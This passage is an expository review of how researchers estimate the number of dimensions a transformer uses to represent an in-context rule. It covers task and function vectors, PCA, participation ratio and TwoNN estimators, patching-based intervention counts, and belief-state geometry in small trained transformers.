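# How many dimensions a language model uses to represent a learned rule or task, and how that number changes with model size

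## What a rule representation is and where it sits in a transformer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise it layer by layer. Some texts, such as a list of countries each followed by its capital, imply a rule. When a transformer processes such a text, its vectors come to carry information about the rule as well as the individual words. Researchers have located some of the information about the rule, copied it from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another, and estimated how many dimensions of the vector it takes up. Published estimates range from about 6 to more than 1,000, partly because research groups counted different things at different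 places in the network.

### The residual stream

A transformer first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, which assigns it a vector of $d$ numbers. Every token position keeps a vector of that length throughout the network. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at any point is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel between layers, since it does no processing itself. The number $d$ is the model's width. It ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones, and is 4,096 in LLaMA-7B, which several of the experiments below use.

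A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of attention head $j$. After the last layer comes a linear readout, the unembedding. It takes the dot product of the final vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the vector at the last position enters the prediction of the next token. Whatever the earlier examples in a prompt contribute to the answer must therefore reach that position through attention heads.

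A location in a transformer is a layer and a token position. GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, produces 1,400 vectors for a 50-token prompt, one for each layer and position, and any of them might represent a rule.

The individual coordinates of these vectors have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change what the model does. Claims about dimensions are therefore about directions and subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional analogues inside the $d$-dimensional space), and a rule that takes up ten dimensions need not correspond to any ten coordinates. Space in the stream is also scarce. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and each attention head writes into a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Whatever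 a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

### Three senses of "learned rule"

Here, "learned" mostly refers to in-context learning, in which the model infers a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". Since the weights stay fixed, the information that the task is "name the color" must be in the activations, the vectors the model computes while processing this prompt.

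A rule can also be something the model learned in training and stores in its weights. The two senses overlap in practice. When a prompt lists countries and capitals, the model already has the capitals in its weights, and the examples only show which stored relation to use. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, contrast this with a rule that exists only in the prompt, which is to answer 0 if a random string has fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. In LLaMA-7B, a single example raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%, while the model needed more than seven examples to pass 80% on the string rule.

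Lastly, the model must track hidden states, which a text implies without stating and which can change from sentence to sentence. One example is what a character in a story believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports that models keep a variable needed to track beliefs in a specific low-rank (low-dimensional) subspace of the residual stream. An in-context rule normally holds for the whole prompt, so the number of dimensions found for a changing state may not apply to a rule.

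Here, *task representation* means the part of an activation that encodes which rule applies, as distinct from the particular input. The two are clearly separated in some small transformers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies networks that must work out which of several transition matrices (tables giving the chance of each next symbol after the current one) generated a sequence. The second attention layer's outputs came to form one cluster per matrix, with up to 128 matrices in the training data. The following MLP combines the attention layer's output with the current symbol to predict the next one.

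### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel and colleagues tested whether a large pretrained model does something similar, compressing a set of examples $S$ into one vector $\theta$ and then applying $\theta$ to a new query. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual stream vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on a real query with no examples and, at the same layer, replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. Copying an activation from one run into another is called patching. The dummy query keeps the real query out of $\theta$, and removing the examples from the second run prevents the later layers from attending to them.

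Across 18 simple tasks and several open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the patch, accuracy was 10–20%. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the prompt was full of present-to-past verb pairs, patching in the vector for "present to gerund" gave the gerund 95% of the time. Hendel and colleagues called $\theta$ a task vector. Other researchers had already used that name for a direction in weight space, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, but in this report it always means an activation.

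In the same month Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, arrived at a related object by asking which attention heads carry the task. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed a rule, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J they kept the 10 heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs,

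$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j},$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen heads. One adds $v_t$ to the residual stream, whereas Hendel's procedure overwrites what is there.

Todd and colleagues extracted the antonym vector from lists of opposites and added it at layer 9 of GPT-J while the model processed the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", where x stands for some word. The vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens from 0.3% to 67.7%. Over six tasks with no examples in the prompt, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the queries that the model gets right when it has ten examples. Adding the average of the residual stream instead, without selecting heads, got GPT-J to only 9.5%, so the method of extracting the vector matters a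 lot.

A task's representation also depends on how the prompt conveys the task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from written instructions ("map a country to its capital") and from examples, using the top 20 attention heads for each. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even a single model therefore has more than one representation of the capitals task.

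### One position or many

Both methods take the rule from a single token. Zheng and colleagues found that this worked for capitals but not for the string-length rule, where patching the final token left LLaMA-7B near the 50% expected from guessing. Performance recovered when they simultaneously patched all the tokens holding the example answers into a prompt whose own examples had random answers. They interpret this to mean that each example forms its own rule vector at its answer position and that all of these vectors contribute to the output.

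The results, all from one model, are less decisive than the claim. For strings made of two letters, accuracy was 0.78 with real examples, 0.57 with a single task vector and 0.66 with the distributed vectors. On a simpler rule, whether a digit is at least 5, a task vector averaged over many prompts did slightly better than the distributed vectors (0.62 versus 0.60).

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that position matters. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, they studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using prompts with a fixed question-and-answer format so that the same formatting tokens recurred in every example of every task. At each of these tokens, they tested whether a simple linear classifier (a probe) could tell from the activation which of 14 tasks the prompt used, and whether patching the activation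 into a prompt without examples made the model perform that task. The probe succeeded almost perfectly at every formatting token once the prompt had shown a full example. Patching worked reliably only at the colon just before the answer. At the other tokens, it restored almost none of the model's performance on most tasks.

Even the vector at that colon was not enough for every rule. On two counting tasks, such as counting how many of three words are colors, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of normal accuracy in all three models. When the task was to output the first, middle and last words of a list, the patched vector was enough for only the first. Li and colleagues suggest that the model forms a usable task representation only for the next small step, just before it is needed, and leaves the rest spread over the context.

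*Single-Position Intervention Fails*, a preprint by Cheng and Zhang (2026), makes a more sweeping claim. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they could decode the task from the last example token with 100% accuracy, yet replacing the activation there changed nothing at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the activations at all the example tokens together at layer 8 switched the task 96% of the time for one favorable pair of tasks, but the average over 56 pairs was 16.7% when they replaced those at the example answers. Their null result confirms that a task can be decodable at a position without the model using it there. It does not refute the task vector, because they never patched the token immediately before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, found the transferable vector.

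The spread-out and single-site accounts may largely describe successive stages of one process. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention in Gemma-2-2B so that the last token could draw on only one example at a time, and extracted a separate function vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the full prompt's function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). On this account, each example holds a partial version of the rule, and attention heads add these up at the final position. Zheng's results on capitals are consistent with this, because patching the answer positions worked best in earlier layers and patching the final token in later ones. The string-length rule showed no such shift from the answer positions to the final token, and what happens there is still unknown.

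### What "the rule occupies *k* dimensions" claims

Averaging the residual stream at a fixed layer and position, over many prompts for the same task with different queries, gives a vector $\mu_t$. This average keeps what the prompts share and loses most of what is specific to particular inputs. Because $\mu_t$ is a single vector, it spans one dimension by construction, regardless of the task or the model's size.

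The dimension count can exceed 1 only when something varies, usually the task within a family. For example, the family might be "add 1", "add 2" and so on up to "add 30", with an average vector for each rule. The task subspace is the smallest subspace that contains the differences between these vectors. If the vectors lie along a line, ordered by addend, the family has dimension 1. If they lie on a circle, it has dimension 2, and if every rule has a direction unrelated to the others, it has dimension 29. In all three cases, "add 5" on its own is a single vector. A family occupies $k$ dimensions when $k$ directions are enough to describe how the representation changes from one rule to another, and the other $d-k$ directions carry little or no information about which rule applies.

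The number of tasks therefore limits how many dimensions a study can find. The differences between the average activations for $N$ tasks span at most $N-1$ dimensions, so Li's 14 tasks could yield at most 13, whatever the model's width. Using individual activations instead of averages removes this limit, but variation due to the inputs can then enter the count. A subspace can also capture the differences between tasks without the model using it, as the gap between probing and patching at Li's formatting tokens shows.

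The rank of a rule, which describes how the rule maps inputs to outputs, is different from $k$, which describes how the representation differs between rules. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyze, one example with input $x$ and output $y$ supports only the rank-one map $yx^\top$, which sends every input to a multiple of $y$. They predicted that a single task vector would fail on rules that need a map of higher rank, and report that it does so in real language models. However, a rule's high rank does not imply a large $k$. For example, the rules "multiply the input vector by $c$", one for each nonzero number $c$, all have full rank, but a model could in principle tell them apart along a single direction.

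## How the number of dimensions is computed

Measured activations never lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, because averaging over finitely many prompts leaves some noise in every direction. The average vectors for 30 rules, for example, will almost always span 29 dimensions, even if the model distinguishes the rules along a single line. Researchers therefore measure how much the activations vary in each direction and decide how much variation a direction needs to count as a dimension. Most use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Two groups that report a "PCA dimension" may have applied PCA to different vectors or used different cutoffs.

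### From prompts to a spectrum

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose a family of $T$ tasks and write $n$ prompts for each, with varied queries. Ideally every task uses the same queries, because otherwise a difference between inputs can pass for a difference between tasks.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the last arrow of the prompt after layer 12.
3. Run the model on every prompt and save the residual stream vector at that location. Call it $h_{t,i}$ for prompt $i$ of task $t$.
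4. Average the vectors for each task, $\mu_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{t,i}$. Alternatively, take differences, by subtracting from each vector the one for the same query under another task or with no examples.
5. Centre the averages by subtracting their overall mean $\bar\mu$.
6. Compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\mu_t-\bar\mu)(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^\top$ and its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a principal component, a direction in the residual stream, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along that direction. The eigenvalues in decreasing order form the spectrum.
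7. Choose $k$. The top $k$ components span the estimated task subspace.

Step 4 can change the count a great deal. Some researchers skip the averaging and run PCA on the individual activations, whose covariance is a sum of two parts:

$$C_{\text{all}} = C_{\text{between tasks}} + C_{\text{within tasks}}.$$

The within-task part comes from differences between prompts for the same task, such as their queries. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides it by $n$. Subtracting a matched prompt removes the part of the query's contribution that is the same under both tasks, but leaves the part that depends on the task. All the activations at one location share a large common component, and without centring (step 5) the first principal component would mostly point along it.

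In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this procedure to how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. They removed the newlines from prose and reinserted them at a fixed line width, between 15 and 150 characters. To predict the next newline, a model has to track the number of characters since the last one. This count is a changing hidden state rather than an in-context rule, but the method is the same, with counts in place of tasks. The researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. They also trained 150 probes, one to recognise each count, and ran PCA on the probes' weight vectors, where six components captured only 82%.

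### Turning the spectrum into one number

Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, which add up to 1. The explained-variance dimension at a cutoff $\tau$, such as 0.95, is the number of components needed to reach that share:

$$k_\tau = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

The cutoff is arbitrary. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives this as its reason for using the participation ratio, which has no cutoff:

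$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $D$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding one tiny eigenvalue hardly changes the participation ratio but raises the rank of the matrix to $D+1$.

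The entropy rank also gives $D$ for $D$ equal eigenvalues. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The participation ratio squares each eigenvalue's share of the total, which makes small shares much smaller, so small eigenvalues count for less in it than in the entropy rank. For any spectrum, the participation ratio is at most the entropy rank, which is at most the strict rank.

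Suppose the eigenvalues are 50, 30, 10, 5 and five of 1, which sum to 100. Their squares sum to 3,530, so the participation ratio is $10{,}000/3{,}530 \approx 2.8$. The entropy is about 1.32, which gives an entropy rank of 3.7. The running totals are 50, 80, 90, 95, 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100, so 3 components reach 90%, 4 reach 95% and 7 reach 98%. The same data therefore has five valid dimension counts between 2.8 and 7, as well as a valid strict rank of 9. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a number of components equal to the participation ratio typically explained 70–80% of the variance, so a participation ratio will usually be smaller than a 95% count on the same activations.

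The gap can be far larger when the spectrum has a long tail, and it then depends on the width of the model. If three eigenvalues are 30 each and the remaining 10 is spread evenly over 1,000 further directions, each of those directions has 0.01. The three large components hold 90% of the variance, and reaching 95% takes 500 more from the tail, for a total of 503. In a wider model, the same 10 might be spread over 4,000 directions, and the total would be 2,003. The participation ratio is 3.7 in both cases. A researcher who compared the two models by their 95% counts would report a fourfold increase, although three directions hold 90% of the variance in both.

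The participation ratio can also change with width. It stayed at 3.7 because the tail's total variance stayed at 10. If each of the 4,000 tail directions instead had a variance of 0.01, as it would with noise of a fixed size per coordinate, the tail's total variance would be 40 and the participation ratio would rise to 6.3.

| Spectrum | 90% count | 95% count | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
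|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10, 5, five of 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| The same, plus one eigenvalue of 900 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Three of 30, and 10 spread over 1,000 directions | 3 | 503 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Three of 30, and 10 spread over 4,000 directions | 3 | 2,003 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Three of 30, and 0.01 in each of 4,000 directions | 2,703 | 3,353 | 6.3 | 51 |

This arithmetic may explain why PCA counts for all of a model's activations grow with width. A reader needs the spectrum itself, or at least counts at several cutoffs, to check this.

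### One degree of freedom, several linear dimensions

All of these numbers measure the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the activations. A curve can span many linear dimensions even though a single number fixes a position along it. For example, if a model represents weekday $\alpha$ by the point $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$ on a circle, one angle identifies the day, but the covariance matrix of the seven points has two equal eigenvalues, so every estimator above gives 2.

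Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the result. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component was an "intensity" direction corresponding to the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone and takes up at least three dimensions.

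Two dimensions could also hold two separate variables, such as latitude and longitude, and PCA alone would still give a count of 2. Engels and colleagues tested for this by rotating the plane through many angles and estimating how much information one coordinate gave about the other. For the GPT-2 weekdays, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits at every angle, so no rotation made them independent.

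The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku also lie along a curve, which twists through the six-dimensional subspace and looks like a helix in the first three components. One can build something similar by adding faster waves to a circle:

$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \cos 3\theta, \sin 3\theta).$$

As $\theta$ goes around once, this point traces a curve with six equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 6, even though only $\theta$ varies. Gurnee and colleagues found that waves of this kind explained at most 10% less variance in the character-count curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number of dimensions.

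The paper attributes the extra dimensions to the need to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very small gaps or very long vectors. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. It also lets an attention head rotate the character-count curve to line it up with a similar curve for line width, and so detect that the end of the line is near. For the number of characters remaining, which the paper covers only below 40, two components captured 92% of the variance. This fits the explanation, since there are fewer values to tell apart, but the evidence is from one model. If the explanation also holds for rules, "add 1" to "add 150" might take up more linear dimensions than "add 1" to "add 10", even though both families have one degree of freedom.

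A linear probe can predict a quantity well even when the model's representation of it spans several linear dimensions. Linear regression predicted the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that a single direction accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count. The activations may also vary with the count in other directions, which the regression does not measure.

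To estimate the number of degrees of freedom directly, researchers look at distances between neighbouring points. The most common method of this kind in the work discussed here is the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Suppose that the points lie on a surface with $m$ degrees of freedom and that their density is constant over this short range. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the $m$-dimensional ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as the $m$th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies closer than $r_2/x$ is $x^{-m}$. Hence the share of points whose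 ratio is at most $\mu$ is

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = -\frac{\ln\big(1-F(\mu)\big)}{\ln \mu}.$$

The result no longer depends on the density. To estimate the dimension $m$, one computes the ratio for each of the $N$ points, sorts the ratios and takes $F$ for the $i$th smallest to be $i/N$. Plotting $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$ should give a straight line through the origin with slope $m$. At the median ratio, $F$ is one half and $m = \ln 2/\ln\mu$. The two neighbours are almost equally far away in high dimensions, so the median ratio falls from 1.41 for 2 dimensions to 1.07 for about 10.

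Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few outliers can change the slope of the fitted line. On a heavy-tailed data set of 20 dimensions, leaving them out raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.01, while a flat subspace needs three dimensions to contain the roll. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best methods that treat each small neighbourhood as flat.

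TwoNN's main weakness is its sensitivity to noise. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a plane. With samples of around 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose as they added points, because the nearest neighbours became so close that noise made up much of the distance between them. Chun and colleagues also found that TwoNN gave much too high a value on noisy synthetic data. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the estimate changes with the distance scale. A single TwoNN value is hard to interpret without checking how the estimate changes with scale.

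The estimator also assumes that points are randomly scattered, which may not hold for a family of rules. If the averages for "add 1" to "add 30" were evenly spaced along a line, almost every point would have its two nearest neighbours at the same distance. Then $\ln\mu$ would be 0 for those points and the slope would be undefined, although the correct dimension is 1. Using individual activations avoids this problem, but the estimate then also counts the dimensions along which the queries vary.

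### What can distort a count

Any linear count based on task averages gives at most $T-1$ dimensions for $T$ tasks. If the tasks are unrelated and their vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the participation ratio is exactly $T-1$ in any model wide enough to hold them. A participation ratio of 6.5 from eight tasks therefore mostly reflects the number of tasks tested. The six components for character count are more informative, because the ceiling there was 149 and orthogonal vectors of equal length would have needed 142 components to reach 95% of the variance. Researchers can check whether the number of tasks is limiting the result by repeating the count on growing subsets of the tasks. If the count keeps rising in step with $T$, the study has too few tasks to measure the dimension of the whole family.

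Too few samples also push the participation ratio down. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation for a table of activations with $P$ prompts and $Q$ recorded coordinates. If $\gamma$ is the true participation ratio, the one computed from the table satisfies, on average,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The formula assumes that all three numbers are large and that the rows and columns are of similar length. With 100 prompts, 4,096 coordinates and a true value of 100, the measured value would be about 49. The bias comes from terms that multiply a sample by itself, and Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over terms with distinct samples. They tested the correction on Llama 3, using the last-token activations for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they kept only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected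 ratio was much too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. Comparing layers on the same prompts is therefore safer than comparing two studies with different numbers of prompts.

Noise in the averages works in the opposite direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which measures the dimension of averaged token representations, gives the covariance of such averages as approximately

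$$C_{\text{measured}} \approx C_{\text{true}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} I,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a token's vector across contexts and $n$ is the number of contexts in the average. The last term adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, as in the bottom row of the table above, and pulls the participation ratio up towards the full width. The size of the error also differs between models. Across training runs that differed only in their random seed, $\sigma^2$ varied by a factor of 700, and it was larger in better models, whose representations depend more on context. A comparison could thus show dimension rising with model quality when only the noise has risen. The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately and compute the covariance between the two sets of averages. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it cancels on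 average.

A few directions with very high variance can dominate the result. The second row of the table adds one eigenvalue of 900 to the first spectrum, and the participation ratio drops from 2.8 to 1.2, although the original nine directions are unchanged. The intensity direction that Engels and colleagues found is a mild example, since keeping only the top two components would have lost part of the circle. Researchers can remove such a direction before counting, or rescale the vectors to the same length, but either step changes what the count measures. They should therefore report the result both with and without it.

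Because of these distortions, a count means little without a baseline. For task averages, a suitable baseline comes from shuffling the task labels among the prompts, so that each "task" becomes a random mixture, and repeating the procedure. Any variance between the shuffled averages comes from sampling and from the queries, and only components whose variance clearly exceeds this are evidence of a task representation. If all the tasks shared the same queries, the shuffle should exchange labels only among prompts with the same query, to preserve this balance.

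### Counting the dimensions that affect the output

A variance count describes how activations differ, and the model may not use those differences. GPT-2 has a weekday circle, but when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day is two days from Monday, it got 8 of 49 right, about as many as guessing would. To find out which dimensions matter for the output, researchers patch part of the vector. Let $h_b$ be the activation in the run they want to change (the base) and $h_s$ the activation in a run with a different task or value (the source). If the columns of $U$ are $k$ orthonormal directions, the patched vector is

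$$h' = h_b + UU^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

It agrees with the source inside the subspace and with the base everywhere else. When $k$ equals the full width $d$, this is ordinary patching of the whole vector. Writing $E(U)$ for the effect on the output, for instance the share of runs that switch to the source task's answer, and $E_{\text{full}}$ for the effect of patching everything, the intervention dimension is

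$$k_{\text{int}} = \min\{k : E(U_k) \ge \tau\, E_{\text{full}}\}.$$

$U_k$ is the best set of $k$ directions the researchers found. A better search might find a smaller set, so the computed number of dimensions is an upper bound.

The principal components are an obvious choice for $U$. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for one character count with the average for another, only within the six-dimensional subspace, at three adjacent early layers and the last two tokens. This was enough to change whether Claude 3.5 Haiku broke the line. They also zeroed the subspace and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random subspace of the same size, since deleting any set of directions may do some damage. Removing the character-count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

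High variance does not guarantee a large effect on the output, so one can also search for $U$ by that effect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called distributed alignment search. The method starts with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, for example that a network comparing two pairs of objects first works out whether each pair matches. Under this hypothesis, one can predict what the output should be if one of these intermediate answers came from a different input. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent then learns a rotation of the activation space such that replacing the first $k$ rotated coordinates with those from the other input gives the predicted output as often as possible. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of replacements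 that give the predicted output.

In this method the researcher has to set $k$ by hand and try several values. Geiger and colleagues did this in the first layer of small feed-forward networks trained on the pairs task. With 16 neurons per layer, they reached accuracies of 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00 using 1, 2 and 8 dimensions per variable. With 32 neurons per layer, they reached 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 using 2, 4 and 16. These results cannot show whether the number of dimensions grows with width, partly because the answer depends on the accuracy cutoff. At 95%, the smallest number of dimensions that passes is 2 in the narrower network and 4 in the wider one, but at 90% it is 2 in both. The two networks were also tested with different numbers of dimensions, and each figure is the best of three runs.

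In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version of the search that also learns the size of the subspace. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA, which had to say whether a price fell between two bounds. One variable in the hypothesized algorithm was whether the price exceeded the lower bound. In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. A count based on averages would give only one dimension for a yes-or-no variable, because its two averages differ along a single direction. The search may have settled on a larger subspace than it needed, or the model may spread the variable over directions that depend on the prices. The result does not distinguish between these explanations.

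A subspace that passes the test may also hold something other than the hypothesized variable. In a version of the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split it almost perfectly into representations of the two words. The corresponding mistake for a rule would be to count dimensions that carry the example answers as dimensions of the rule.

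The search can even succeed by chance. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, whose answers were no better than guessing. It found nothing in small networks, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search through. Wu and colleagues reached up to 69% on a randomly initialized LLaMA-7B, against 66% for always giving the most common answer, but accuracy fell to 0% when they changed the prompts or used a different random model. In the trained model, Alpaca, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best locations. Since a wider model has more directions to search through, comparing intervention dimensions across model sizes requires an untrained control at each width and a test on prompts not used in the search.

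## Small transformers trained on tasks of known dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a rule in a pretrained language model, so researchers can't check their estimates against it. Some therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences. Because they design the process that generates the sequences, they can work out in advance how many dimensions an ideal predictor needs, and then count how many the trained network uses.

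### Belief states and the Mess3 triangle

The generating process is usually a hidden Markov model. At each step it moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The transformer receives only the tokens. The best prediction of the next token depends on the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

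Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, used a family of such models called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. In one setting, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability $x = 0.15$. The state it arrives in emits its own token 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. Let the row vector $\eta$ be the belief state, and let $T^{(z)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ and emitting token $z$. After token $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

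$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. Before any tokens, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 0, it becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second 0 takes it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a 1 in second place takes it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

The three probabilities always sum to 1, so every belief is a point on a two-dimensional triangle. The beliefs produced by different sequences form a fractal on this triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences, ran PCA on its final residual stream and found a closely matching fractal.

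The residual stream after attention, but before the MLP, showed a different fractal. Bayes' rule works recursively, since each new belief depends on the previous one, but an attention head can only add up one contribution from each earlier token. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the belief that this restriction allows at position $d$:

$$b_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(\pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi\big).$$

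Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, $\pi T^{|z_s}$ is the belief after token $z_s$ alone, and $T$ is the transition matrix regardless of token. The formula computes each token's correction as if it were the only token, then multiplies that correction by $1-3x$, or 0.55, at each later step. For the sequence 0, 1 the formula gives about (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the exact belief. The attention weights in the trained network decayed at the predicted rate.

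Every term in the sum lies in the plane of the triangle, so the approximation takes up two dimensions, just as the exact belief does, and counting dimensions cannot distinguish them. The count also does not show how many attention heads the network needs. If $x$ is above 1/3, the factor $1-3x$ is negative, and a token's influence changes sign with every step. Attention weights are never negative, so a single head cannot reproduce these sign changes, and the network has to combine several heads even though the triangle still has two dimensions.

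### Several hidden variables at once

A single three-state process is a weak test, because there are few alternatives to two dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes in parallel. Three were Mess3 processes and two were Bloch Walk processes, whose predictive state also has two free numbers. At every step, each process emits a sub-token that the transformer doesn't see, and the transformer receives one token that stands for the combination. There are $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations, and nothing about a token indicates that it has parts.

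A network could keep track of the five processes in two ways. A joint representation has a coordinate for every combination of the processes' latent coordinates, while a factored representation gives each process a subspace of its own. If process $n$ has $d_n$ latent coordinates, the two need

$$k_{\text{joint}} = \prod_n d_n - 1, \qquad k_{\text{factored}} = \sum_n (d_n - 1)$$

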